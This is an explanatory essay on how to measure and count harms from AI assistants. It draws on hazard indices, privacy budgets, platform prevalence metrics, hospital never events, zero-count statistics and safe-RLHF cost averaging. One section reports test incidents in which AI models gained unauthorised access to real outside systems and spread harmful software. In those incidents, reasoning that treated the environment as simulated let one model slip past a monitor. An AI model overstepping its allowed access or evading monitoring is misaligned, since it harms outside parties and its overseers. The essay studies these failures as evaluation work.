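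The index is easy to misuse. In its guidance on mixtures, EPA recommends the index for chemicals that act in a similar way, and calls for a separate index for each harm. A disclosed address therefore does not belong in the index for dependence. Each limit must also be based on the harm the index measures. In EPA's illustrative mixture of six chemicals, the index for reproductive harm is 2.7 if each limit comes from whichever effect appears at the lowest dose, but only 0.8 if the limits come from reproductive harm where data allow. An AI reviewer would make the same error by using a flattery limit designed for people in a manic episode to score dependence in everyone.

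EPA advises rounding the index to one significant digit, which is sensible because little is known about whether the effects of chemicals in a mixture add up. Of 462 studies of chemical interactions the agency reviewed, only four predicted what would have happened without any interaction. For AI, the limits themselves are still guesses, so a reviewer would mainly use an index of 1.7 for dependence to decide which users to look at more closely.

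### Privacy-loss budgets

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member, usually by adding random noise to the results. It is a rare case where people can prove how exposures add up. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it. NIST has published guidelines for checking vendors' claims about it.

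A number called ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7, so an observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that a certain person is in the database can become at most 73 per cent sure.

The sum of the privacy losses from separate queries is an upper bound on their combined loss, and *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) covers several theorems for calculating such bounds. It compares the designer's task to dividing a sum of money. The Urban Institute's *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* (2023) calls the overall limit a privacy-loss budget. Lecture notes from OpenDP, an open-source software project, show how a program can enforce this limit. Before answering a query, the program compares the query's ε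 with what is left of the budget. If enough is left, it answers and subtracts that ε from the budget. Otherwise, it refuses. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.3 for each query, it answers three queries and refuses the fourth.

The budget has no decay factor, because an observer can keep the old answers indefinitely. It also applies before the next exposure, whereas the hazard index describes past exposures.

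An AI operator can copy differential privacy's method of adding up losses, but usually not its proof that the total stays within a limit. An assistant that quotes a medical record adds no noise, so no finite ε describes the privacy loss. A hard cap on flattery would rest on an estimated dose-response curve, and refusing to talk to a user who had reached it might itself do harm. Li and colleagues ask for proportionate safeguards that preserve useful assistance and informed choice. An assistant that became more neutral as the user's total exposure to flattery rose would fit that better than one that stopped answering.

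### Meta's prevalence metric

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has published a large-scale exposure metric for years. Meta's *Sharing results*, which the company updated in November 2024, defines prevalence as an estimate of "the percentage of times people see violating content". In other words,

prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Meta samples views and labels the content that people saw. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this method to air monitoring. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one, so the metric reflects what people see rather than everything on the site. It also captures posts that Meta's filters missed, which a count of removals cannot do.

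In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15 to 0.16 per cent at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the increase to world events.

The comparison with air is a good one, but it also shows that prevalence, as a concentration, leaves out time. A person who scrolls for four hours receives about four times the dose of a person who scrolls for one.

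The choice of denominator explains much of the dispute over Meta's numbers. A complaint by 33 US states, which Social Media Today describes, contrasted Meta's figure of 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000 with an internal survey in which 19.3 per cent of Instagram users and 17.6 per cent of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination. These figures can both be accurate because the first is a share of views and the others are shares of users. If 1 view in 1,000 contains hate speech, a person who sees 200 posts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one hateful post (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over alleged harm to minors and deception, in agreements that could cost it about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

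*Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the Australian charity the Online Hate Prevention Institute, argues for a different denominator. It responds to Meta's evidence to a public inquiry into antisemitism in July 2026, where a Meta director said that prevalence remained low. SBS News covered the appearance in *Social media platforms under fire again at Antisemitism Royal Commission* (2026). The institute prefers an annual rate of views per 100,000 people, the form used for crime statistics, and calculates 577,430 views of hateful material per 100,000 Australian Facebook users. That is nearly six views per person per year, which is easier to picture than a fraction of a per cent. However, its worldwide total of 5.8 billion views is inconsistent with the Australian rate, at which 3 billion users would see about 17 billion.

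The institute also points out that Facebook cut its removals of hate speech by 79 per cent with little or no effect on prevalence. It says this "should not be possible" unless the removed posts would never have been seen or the metric is failing. The first explanation is quite plausible, since a post that nobody sees adds nothing to prevalence. Meta could test it by publishing how many views such posts receive when it leaves them up.

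A larger gap is in the numerator, which includes only content that breaks Meta's own rules. Arturo Bejar, who once ran Facebook's user-protection teams, told a US Senate subcommittee that well over 90 per cent of the problems users reported in 2015 did not violate policy. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023) reports that 51 per cent of Instagram users surveyed had a negative experience in a given week. Of those, 1 per cent reported the content, and 2 per cent of the reports led to its removal, so about one in 10,000 of the users surveyed got content removed. Among users aged 13 to 15, about 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances within seven days. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), Meta replied that such surveys are one part of its safety work and had led to features such as comment warnings.

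Surveys have their own errors. The research team's first estimate for unwanted advances was 24.4 per cent, almost twice the revised one. But audits of prevalence figures can't replace surveys. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that the auditor EY found the company's figures for late 2021 fairly stated according to the specified criteria. An audit of that kind checks whether a company followed its definition, and the dispute is about the definition. An AI company that counted only replies that break its policy would likewise miss most flattery, even if it counted carefully.

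### What to report beside the headline number

The rate of harm can fall while the total rises. Suppose an assistant gives 1 million replies a month, and 0.10 per cent are harmful. A year later it gives 3 million a month, and 0.05 per cent are harmful. The rate has halved, but the number of harmful replies has risen from 1,000 to 1,500. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reported a fall in the rate, but readers would have needed the number of views to know whether the total had also fallen.

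The total is ambiguous too. If usage tripled because the number of users tripled, the average user now receives half as many harmful replies. If the same people use the assistant three times as much, each receives 50% more. The operator should therefore publish the rate, the total number of harmful exposures, the number of users and the average number of exposures per user.

That average can hide a small group with very heavy exposure. If 990 users each have a total dose of 1 and ten each have a total dose of 101, the average is 2, the same as if everyone had 2. The ten heavy users receive just over half of the whole dose. Alongside the average, the operator should report how many people are above a stated level and what share of the dose goes to the most exposed 1 per cent. Both figures require a total for each person, so an operator that samples replies at random can't produce them afterwards.

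Multiplying frequency by severity can also give the same score to agents that fail in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its expected severity. An agent that commits violations of severity 0.1 in 10 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits violations of severity 1 in 1 per cent of tasks. The paper keeps this score out of its overall reliability average because good results elsewhere would obscure rare catastrophes. Publishing frequency and severity separately would distinguish the two agents.

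Adding intensity scores may not be valid. When raters label replies "mild", "moderate" or "severe", they rank them but don't establish how many mild replies equal a severe one. Suppose version A of an assistant gives a user five mild replies and version B gives two severe ones. If the labels are scored 1, 2 and 3, A totals 5 and B totals 6, so A looks safer. If a severe reply is only twice as bad as a mild one, B totals 4 and looks safer. Raters could agree on every label without settling which version is safer. Squaring the scores to calculate a toxic load doesn't help, because 1, 4 and 9 are also guesses about how much worse each level is than the one below.

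The operator should report the number of replies at each level beside the total, and say whether the ranking stays the same under other plausible spacings between levels. A better scale would be based on measured effects. If one severe reply raised users' scores on a dependence questionnaire as much as eight mild ones, the reviewer could score it 8 and each mild reply 1, and would have a reason to add the scores together.

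## Counting breaches and estimating how often they happen

Reviewers can count breaches without deciding how many mild replies equal a severe one. But they will reach the same count only if they agree on what a breach is, and they still have to work out what a small count, or zero, implies about the system. English hospitals have faced the same problems since 2009, when the National Health Service (NHS) introduced "never events", a list of mistakes, such as operating on the wrong knee, that hospitals should always be able to prevent.

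### Defining a breach

NHS Improvement's *Never Events policy and framework* (2018) sets the conditions for classing a type of event as a Never Event. The type of event must be able to cause serious harm or death, must have happened before, and must be easy to define and recognise. It must also be "wholly preventable" because strong barriers against it already exist. An individual case counts even if the patient comes to no harm.

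NHS Improvement's *Never Events list 2018* (2018) defines precisely what counts as a never event. Surgery on the wrong site counts once the surgeon begins to alter the patient's body permanently, for example with an incision that will scar. A dentist who pulls the wrong tooth and immediately puts it back has still caused a never event. A fall from a window counts if the device that limits how far the window opens was already damaged, but not if the patient deliberately disabled it just before falling.

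A definition for the leaked medical record could be equally specific:

| What the reviewer must decide | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| The event | The assistant shows a user health information about another identifiable person, without permission |
| The evidence | The log contains the text the user received, and a check confirms that it came from a real record |
| Attempts | If a filter stops the reply before the user receives it, the reviewer logs a near miss |
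| The number | One breach for each person whose information a new reader sees, labelled with the fault that caused it |

An invented diagnosis would fail the evidence test and belong under another definition, such as false statements about a person. Near misses don't count as breaches, but they help predict how many occur. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 disclosures and logs 297 near misses in a month, about three disclosures probably got through.

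The NHS requirement that never events be wholly preventable is a poor model for AI. The 2018 list excludes surgery at the wrong level of the spine until professional bodies develop a reliable barrier, although the lack of a barrier doesn't reduce the harm to the patient. The official wording also varies, and *The never ending story of never events in the NHS* quotes later guidance that uses "largely preventable". A breach definition should describe what happened and leave preventability to the investigation. Otherwise a developer could keep failures off its list of breaches by showing that it has no good defence against them.

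One fault can also cause many events. Suppose a wrong setting lets an assistant show 500 patients' records to strangers in one afternoon. The harm score should reflect all 500 patients, but a reviewer predicting the next failure has seen only one fault. Treating it as 500 independent events would make the estimated rate look far more certain than it is, so the log needs to record both the number of patients affected and the number of faults.

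Under *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAIs) in NHSN* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a repeat of the same infection within a specified time window doesn't count as a new one. In January 2026, CDC extended the window for bone infections to the patient's whole hospital stay. A change like that can lower the count without preventing any infections, so anyone who changes a counting rule should publish counts under both the old and new rules for a while.

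Clear definitions seem to help people count breaches. For the year to March 2017, NHS England (2020) counted 445 never events and found only three reports that did not appear to meet the definition. These figures do not cover unreported cases.

### Whether never-event policies reduced harm

Hospitals track some failures as rates instead. For bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes into a large vein, CDC collects the number of days patients have a line in place. Two infections in 4,000 line days is a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 line days. Some infections occur even with good care, and the rate shows whether a hospital has more infections than its use of central lines would explain. By contrast, hospitals must fully investigate every never event, however many operations they perform.

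The evidence that never-event policies reduced harm is weak. According to NHS England (2024), the events that became rarer were largely those with strong physical controls, while events that depend on staff following procedures stayed about as common. The clearest success was in cases where staff mistakenly connected patients who needed oxygen to ordinary air, which fell from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23. NHS England thinks these cases probably fell because of an order to remove most of the air flowmeters, not because the event was on the never-event list.

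The United States tried financial pressure in October 2008, when Medicare, the public insurer for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain complications it considered preventable. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) studied 398 hospitals or hospital systems and found that the policy had no measurable effect on two of the targeted infections. Rates of both had been falling long before the policy, and so had the rate of a type of pneumonia that it didn't target.

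*Effect of Medicare's nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions* (Waters, 2015) found that, across 1,381 hospitals, the trends for the same two infections improved by 10 and 11 per cent, while falls and pressure ulcers showed no significant improvement. Lee and colleagues' comparison with an untargeted infection gives good reason to doubt that the policy had much effect. If it did help, it was where hospitals already had effective methods of prevention, which fits the English experience.

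A later programme cut Medicare payments by 1 per cent for the worst-performing quarter of hospitals. Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, found no significant effect on surgical infections, but the estimates were imprecise. For colon surgery, one comparison was compatible with anything from 3 fewer infections per 1,000 patients to 10 more.

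An AI developer that adopts a breach list should therefore expect most of its improvement to come from the controls it builds after each breach, such as removing an agent's permission to delete backups.

### When to close a record

A breach record lists what happened and can also restrict what the operator may do next, for example by blocking a new release. The list of what happened should never expire. NHS Improvement doesn't let hospitals downgrade an old never event when the definition changes. Hospitals may correct a report that was wrong from the start if they record who approved the correction and why.

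A permanent restriction would treat a system that leaked one record five years ago the same as a system that leaked one yesterday. It would also give the operator little reason to fix the fault and some reason to relaunch the same model under a new name.

Ending the restriction after a fixed time is easy to administer, but waiting does not fix the fault. An assistant that holds 1,000 conversations a month could go a year without receiving the kind of request that caused the leak.

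Closing the record after a verified fix is the best of these rules, though it requires the most work. The reviewer should reproduce the failure on the old version, show that it no longer happens on the new one, try variations, and then watch the system in use. If the fault caused one leak per 100,000 conversations, 300,000 conversations without a leak would be good evidence of improvement, because an unrepaired system would have only about a 5 per cent chance of producing no leaks in that many. At 1,000 conversations a month that would take 25 years, so the reviewer of a little-used system has to rely on direct tests.

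If a breach recurs, the record of the earlier one should be reopened. NHS Improvement treats repeated never events of the same type as a sign that earlier investigations missed the problem or that the resulting changes failed.

### What a count of zero can show

If each conversation has a probability p of containing a breach, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

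e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a particular operation.

Finding no breach in 1,000,000 checked conversations therefore puts an upper bound of about 3 per million on the breach rate. At that bound, a service with 100 million conversations a day could still have 300 breaches a day, though the true number may be zero. If the service had 100 breaches a day, a random sample of a million conversations would contain none about 37 per cent of the time (e⁻¹).

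The calculation assumes that the reviewer drew the conversations at random from real use. A million test conversations that the developer wrote don't give a bound on the breach rate for real users, who may ask for things the developer never thought of.

Upper bounds can also mislead in comparisons. Suppose system A has no breaches in a million conversations and system B has two. If a reviewer reports the upper bound of 3 per million for A and the ordinary estimate of 2 per million for B, B looks safer even though it had more breaches. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and also against combining bounds, which makes the result even more pessimistic. If a reviewer checks the same million conversations for twenty types of breach and finds none, adding the twenty bounds gives 60 per million. But the bound for all twenty types together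 is still 3 per million, because the reviewer saw a million conversations without a breach of any type.

When no breaches have been observed, earlier evidence can give a better estimate than zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to use such evidence. For example, if the previous version of an assistant had two breaches in a million conversations and the new one has none in a million, a reviewer who considers the versions equivalent can pool them and estimate 1 breach per million. If the developer has rebuilt the assistant, the reviewer should give the old figures less weight and state how much.

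### Small counts and chance

When breaches are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k breaches is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ ÷ k!

A 95 per cent interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count, k. Its lower limit is the value at which a count of k or more would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and its upper limit is the value at which a count of k or fewer would have the same chance.

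| Breaches found in 1 million conversations | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

With zero breaches, the upper limit is 3.7 here and 3.0 under the rule of three, because this interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at the top and the rule of three allows 5 per cent. The range is very wide for small counts. With four breaches, the highest plausible rate is more than nine times the lowest.

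The English figures show how much monthly counts can vary by chance. Never events averaged 37 a month over the year, but rose to 49 in November 2016 and fell to 31 in December. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so a constant rate should produce a variance of about 37. The variance of the twelve monthly counts is about 40, so the variation looks like chance, and the December fall would be weak evidence that a safety campaign had worked. The fall in oxygen mistakes from 50 to 8 looks too large to be chance, because the intervals for the two counts, 37 to 66 and 3.5 to 15.8, do not overlap.

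These intervals are too narrow when events come in bursts. If one wrong setting exposed 500 records, the reviewer should calculate the interval for one fault and separately consider how many people such a fault could affect.

### Detectors that miss breaches

So far the calculations assume that the reviewer notices every breach in the sample. If the detector catches only a share s of them, the bound for a count of zero becomes

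p ≈ 3 ÷ (s × n)

If a detector catches 60 per cent of breaches and finds none in a million conversations, the upper bound on the breach rate is 5 per million, or 500 breaches a day in the service with 100 million daily conversations. If the detector finds six, the best estimate is that ten breaches occurred in the million conversations, with an interval from about 4 to 22.

A reviewer can estimate s by planting known breaches and measuring the share the detector finds. Even if it finds all 20 of 20, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of breaches, with 95 per cent confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Planted breaches may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the estimate of s would be too high.

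### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All four tests came from the same outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The number of breaches depends on what is counted. Anthropic counts four incidents, but one of them consists of four separate runs that attacked the same target, which makes seven runs. In the most serious incident, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that Claude Mythos 5 had published, so counting affected systems would give a higher number. Counting faulty test partners would give one.

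Anthropic also changed its judgement. When it first disclosed three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm (recklessness). Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

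If the definition of a breach had depended on what the model believed, it would have excluded these incidents in July and included them in September, although the damage was the same. It is safer to define a breach as unauthorised access to a real system and consider the model's reasoning during the investigation.

The investigation did find differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed almost without question that the exercise covered it. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5 per cent of the time, so the better outcome was probably luck. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

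Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In another simulation, based on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, none of the production models, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. A reviewer with only the second result could have calculated a reassuringly low upper bound on the rate of attacks, but it would have been valid only for that scenario.

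The 82 per cent is not a rate for real use either, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The surroundings were also simulated, so any model that concluded this was correct.

The estimated rate of incidents depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. A later search covered about 481 million and found four, or 1 in 120 million. But the later search was designed to include many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models are safer. To estimate the risk, a reviewer would need to know how often a model has both an open connection and a task that it can't complete legitimately.

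The first search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic also tested whether its offline monitoring would have caught the three earlier incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. An average catch rate can therefore seem acceptable even if the detector misses almost all of the actions in the worst breach.

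Isolating the tests from the internet would fix the configuration fault, and the reviewer could close that record once someone verified the isolation. The models' behaviour needs a separate record that should stay open. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better in the new exercise but still took severely harmful actions in 31 and 33 per cent of runs.

### Whether counting discourages reporting

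A serious objection to counting breaches is that people will stop reporting them. The NHS abolished fines for never events in 2018 because of this concern, after hearing that they reinforced a culture of blame, but this did not solve the problem. NHS England's *Never Events framework* summarises a 2024 consultation in which 8 per cent of respondents considered the framework effective and 66 per cent considered it unfit for purpose. Many said that the name itself encouraged blame. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent all staff. NHS England is looking for a replacement and keeping the existing system until it has one.

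American billing records suggest that penalties can change how hospitals record infections more than how they care for patients. Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues found in *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy* that hospitals billed for fewer catheter infections immediately after Medicare stopped paying extra for them, but warned that changes in coding may be responsible. Lee and colleagues saw no such drop in infection surveillance data, which makes that explanation more likely.

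Official figures can also improve without a matching improvement in other data. Federal bodies reported a 23.5 per cent fall in pressure ulcers over four years. *Quality Improvement Initiatives Need Rigorous Evaluation* (Averill, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) found that the number of severe ulcers in insurance claims had not changed, even though hospitals had a financial reason to report fewer.

One reply to the objection is to separate the record of a breach from the punishment for it, as American aviation does. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, though it can still find that a violation occurred. The protection doesn't cover crimes or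 accidents. An AI company could similarly promise not to punish an engineer who promptly reports a breach, while keeping the breach in the count and treating deliberate concealment as a serious failure.

Voluntary reports are good for finding faults but unsuitable for estimating rates, because an increase in reports may mean more mistakes or more honest reporting. Estimating the rate requires checking a random sample of conversations, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report mistakes.

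The aviation model protects individuals, but a company that publishes its breaches still risks its reputation. Anthropic published its July findings nine days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its models, so one company's openness can encourage another's. Ranking companies by raw counts would discourage that openness, since Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four only because it later scanned transcripts that its first search had missed.

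Suppose company A checks a million conversations with a detector that catches 90 per cent of breaches and finds nine. Company B checks 100,000 with a detector that catches half and finds one. A's count is nine times B's, but its estimated rate is half of B's, at 10 breaches per million conversations compared with 20. The intervals are about 5 to 19 per million for A and 0.5 to 111 for B, so the evidence doesn't show which system is safer. Readers can see that B searched much less thoroughly only if each company publishes the number of conversations it checked and its detector's catch rate beside the count.

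## Keeping good behaviour from cancelling failures

A company that publishes a count of breaches will usually want to publish its successes too. This does no harm if the two are reported separately, but it becomes a problem when a formula combines them so that good results lower the score for failures. Developers rarely decide to allow this offsetting, which tends to arise because the formula subtracts successes from failures.

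### How safe answers came to earn credit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer. Because helpfulness and safety often conflict, it trains a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is.

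Annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues coded harmful answers as +1 and harmless ones as −1, and trained the cost model to give each answer a score with the matching sign. The model also learned to rank answers, so a very safe answer could get a much lower score than a barely safe one.

None of this matters until somebody adds up the costs. The original aim was a cost of zero or less for every answer. Dai and colleagues found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

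average of C + d ≤ 0

where C is the cost of an answer and d is a margin that the developer chooses. In an average, a negative cost is a credit. Suppose every safe answer costs −10 and every unsafe one costs 5. With no margin, the chatbot meets the limit as long as no more than two thirds of its answers are unsafe. A margin of 5 reduces that to one third. The margin helps, but nobody can say how much without knowing how negative the safe answers are.

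In practice the method did far better than this worst case, although the limit on the average didn't guarantee that it would. After three rounds of training, workers judged 2.45 per cent of answers to the test questions harmful, down from 53.08 per cent.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a chatbot gives two answers, with costs of −10 (safe) and 5 (unsafe). The average is −2.5, so the chatbot passes despite the unsafe answer.

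### Replacing C with max(C, 0)

Peng and colleagues fix this by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0), which leaves positive costs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The two answers now have costs of 0 and 5, so their average is 2.5 and the chatbot fails. Because no negative costs remain to cancel positive ones, the average can be zero only if every answer is safe.

During training, their method sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It rewards safe answers only for being helpful, so the chatbot gains nothing by making a refusal more emphatic. It scores unsafe answers on both helpfulness and harm, and the penalty for harm grows as long as violations continue, up to a cap.

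| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | With max(C, 0) | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With max(C, 0) | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

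Safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average cost of the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF. That average is −6.92, well below zero, yet the same cost model rates 23 per cent of the answers unsafe. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model that already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training on the average made the model no safer, while training with max(C, 0) kept reducing the number of unsafe answers.

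The cost model that judged these answers had also guided the training, so its scores could be too favourable. GPT-4 scored every model lower on a different set of prompts but ranked them in the same order. It still rated 28 per cent of the best Alpaca model's answers as not safe, so removing the credit for safe answers left many unsafe ones.

Both papers are old, and their models are tiny and weak by current standards. But the arithmetic by which good behaviour offsets failures in a score is the same for any model.

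### Cancelling and diluting

With max(C, 0), good answers can no longer cancel bad ones, but they can still lower the average. Adding 98 safe answers to Peng and colleagues' example would reduce the average from 2.5 to 0.05, enough to meet a limit of 0.1.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on an average may not limit the share of failures, even when no value is negative. They study fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a new task and can make it less safe. If 4 per cent of safety examples get worse by 2 units and the rest stay the same, the average deterioration is 0.08. This meets a limit of 0.1, although each of those examples has deteriorated by twenty times the limit.

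They therefore limit the share directly. No more than 5 per cent of the examples may get worse by more than 0.1, compared with the model before fine-tuning. A share jumps whenever an example crosses the line, which makes it awkward to train on, so they use a stricter substitute. With their settings, the substitute simplifies to

average of max(deterioration, 0) ≤ 0.005

This applies Peng and colleagues' repair to the change in safety. It limits the share of examples that get worse by more than a given amount, because if more than 5 per cent got worse by more than 0.1, those examples alone would push the average above 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. So an average can control how many answers fail, provided that none of the values in it are negative and the limit on the average is low enough for the size of failure that matters.

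In the main tests, half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Before fine-tuning, a small Qwen model gave harmful answers to 35 per cent of dangerous test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on a text-classification task raised that to 55 per cent, while fine-tuning with the limit left it at 34. Llama 3.1 started at 79 per cent, and ended at 91 with ordinary fine-tuning and 78 with the limit. The limit prevented deterioration in both models, but Llama still answered most dangerous prompts harmfully, so a developer who limits only deterioration needs to start with a safe model.

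### Limits on the tail and on each answer

Suppose three systems each give 100 answers, and each answer is given a penalty. System A gets −10 on 80 answers and 5 on the other 20. System B gets −1 on 99 answers and 20 on the remaining one. System C gets −0.5 on all 100.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −7.00 | −0.79 | −0.50 |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
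| Share of unsafe answers | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of the worst five | 5.0 | 3.2 | −0.5 |
| Worst answer | 5 | 20 | −0.5 |

The plain average ranks A first and C last, while ranking by share of unsafe answers reverses that order. Whether B is better than A depends on whether one terrible answer matters more than twenty moderately bad ones. Even when only the worst five answers are averaged, safe answers can partly offset failures, since four of B's five are safe and pull the figure down from 20.

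Testing the average more carefully doesn't stop good answers from cancelling unsafe ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back part of the data and accept a trained model only if they can be confident that its average cost is within the limit. This protects against a lucky sample. But suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, half with a cost of −10 and half with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5 and its 95 per cent upper bound is about −2.4, so the model passes easily with 5,000 unsafe answers, and more data with the same split would only bring the bound closer to −2.5.

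The order of the steps also matters. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) take the average first and then apply max, which turns an average of −2.5 into 0 and penalises nothing. Their cost model reduces this problem because its scores run from 0 to 1, but any score below the limit can still offset one above it. If the limit were 0.5, answers scored 0.05 and 0.9 would average 0.475 and pass. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and argue that limiting every answer would make training brittle because it would depend on the single worst violation.

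They also point out a fault in the Safe RLHF cost model that matters more once safe answers stop earning credit. When the model compares two harmless answers, it has to rate one as more harmful. Five answers produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can push a harmless answer's score above zero. In one example, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and a reply suggesting a locksmith gets an unsafe score. If the zero point is misplaced, max(C, 0) counts harmless answers like this one as violations.

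*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the answers with the highest cost scores. One version counts only the tail, the worst part of the distribution. The cost model classed 97 per cent of this version's answers as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF, even though its average cost was higher. This is the most direct evidence that an average can rank two trained models the wrong way round. However, the tail-weighted model was less helpful, and its lead nearly vanished on attack prompts from outside the training data. On those prompts, an independent AI judge preferred it in 29 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25 per cent, with the rest tied.

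Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a limit for each training example. A limit on the average penalises every violation at the same rate, whereas their method gives each example its own penalty rate, which rises while that example stays over its limit. When they tried tightening the average limit instead, on a search-ranking task, the largest violations remained.

In Hounie and colleagues' safety experiment, the model trained under the stricter rule refused all the unsafe test prompts and lost 5 per cent on a standard measure of helpfulness. Models trained with average limits lost 9 per cent to reach the same refusal rate. Hounie and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of a single penalty weight for all prompts, which penalises easy prompts too heavily. On a second test set, though, a classifier judged only about 96 per cent of the stricter model's answers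 harmless. Meeting the limit on training examples doesn't guarantee that every later answer will meet it.

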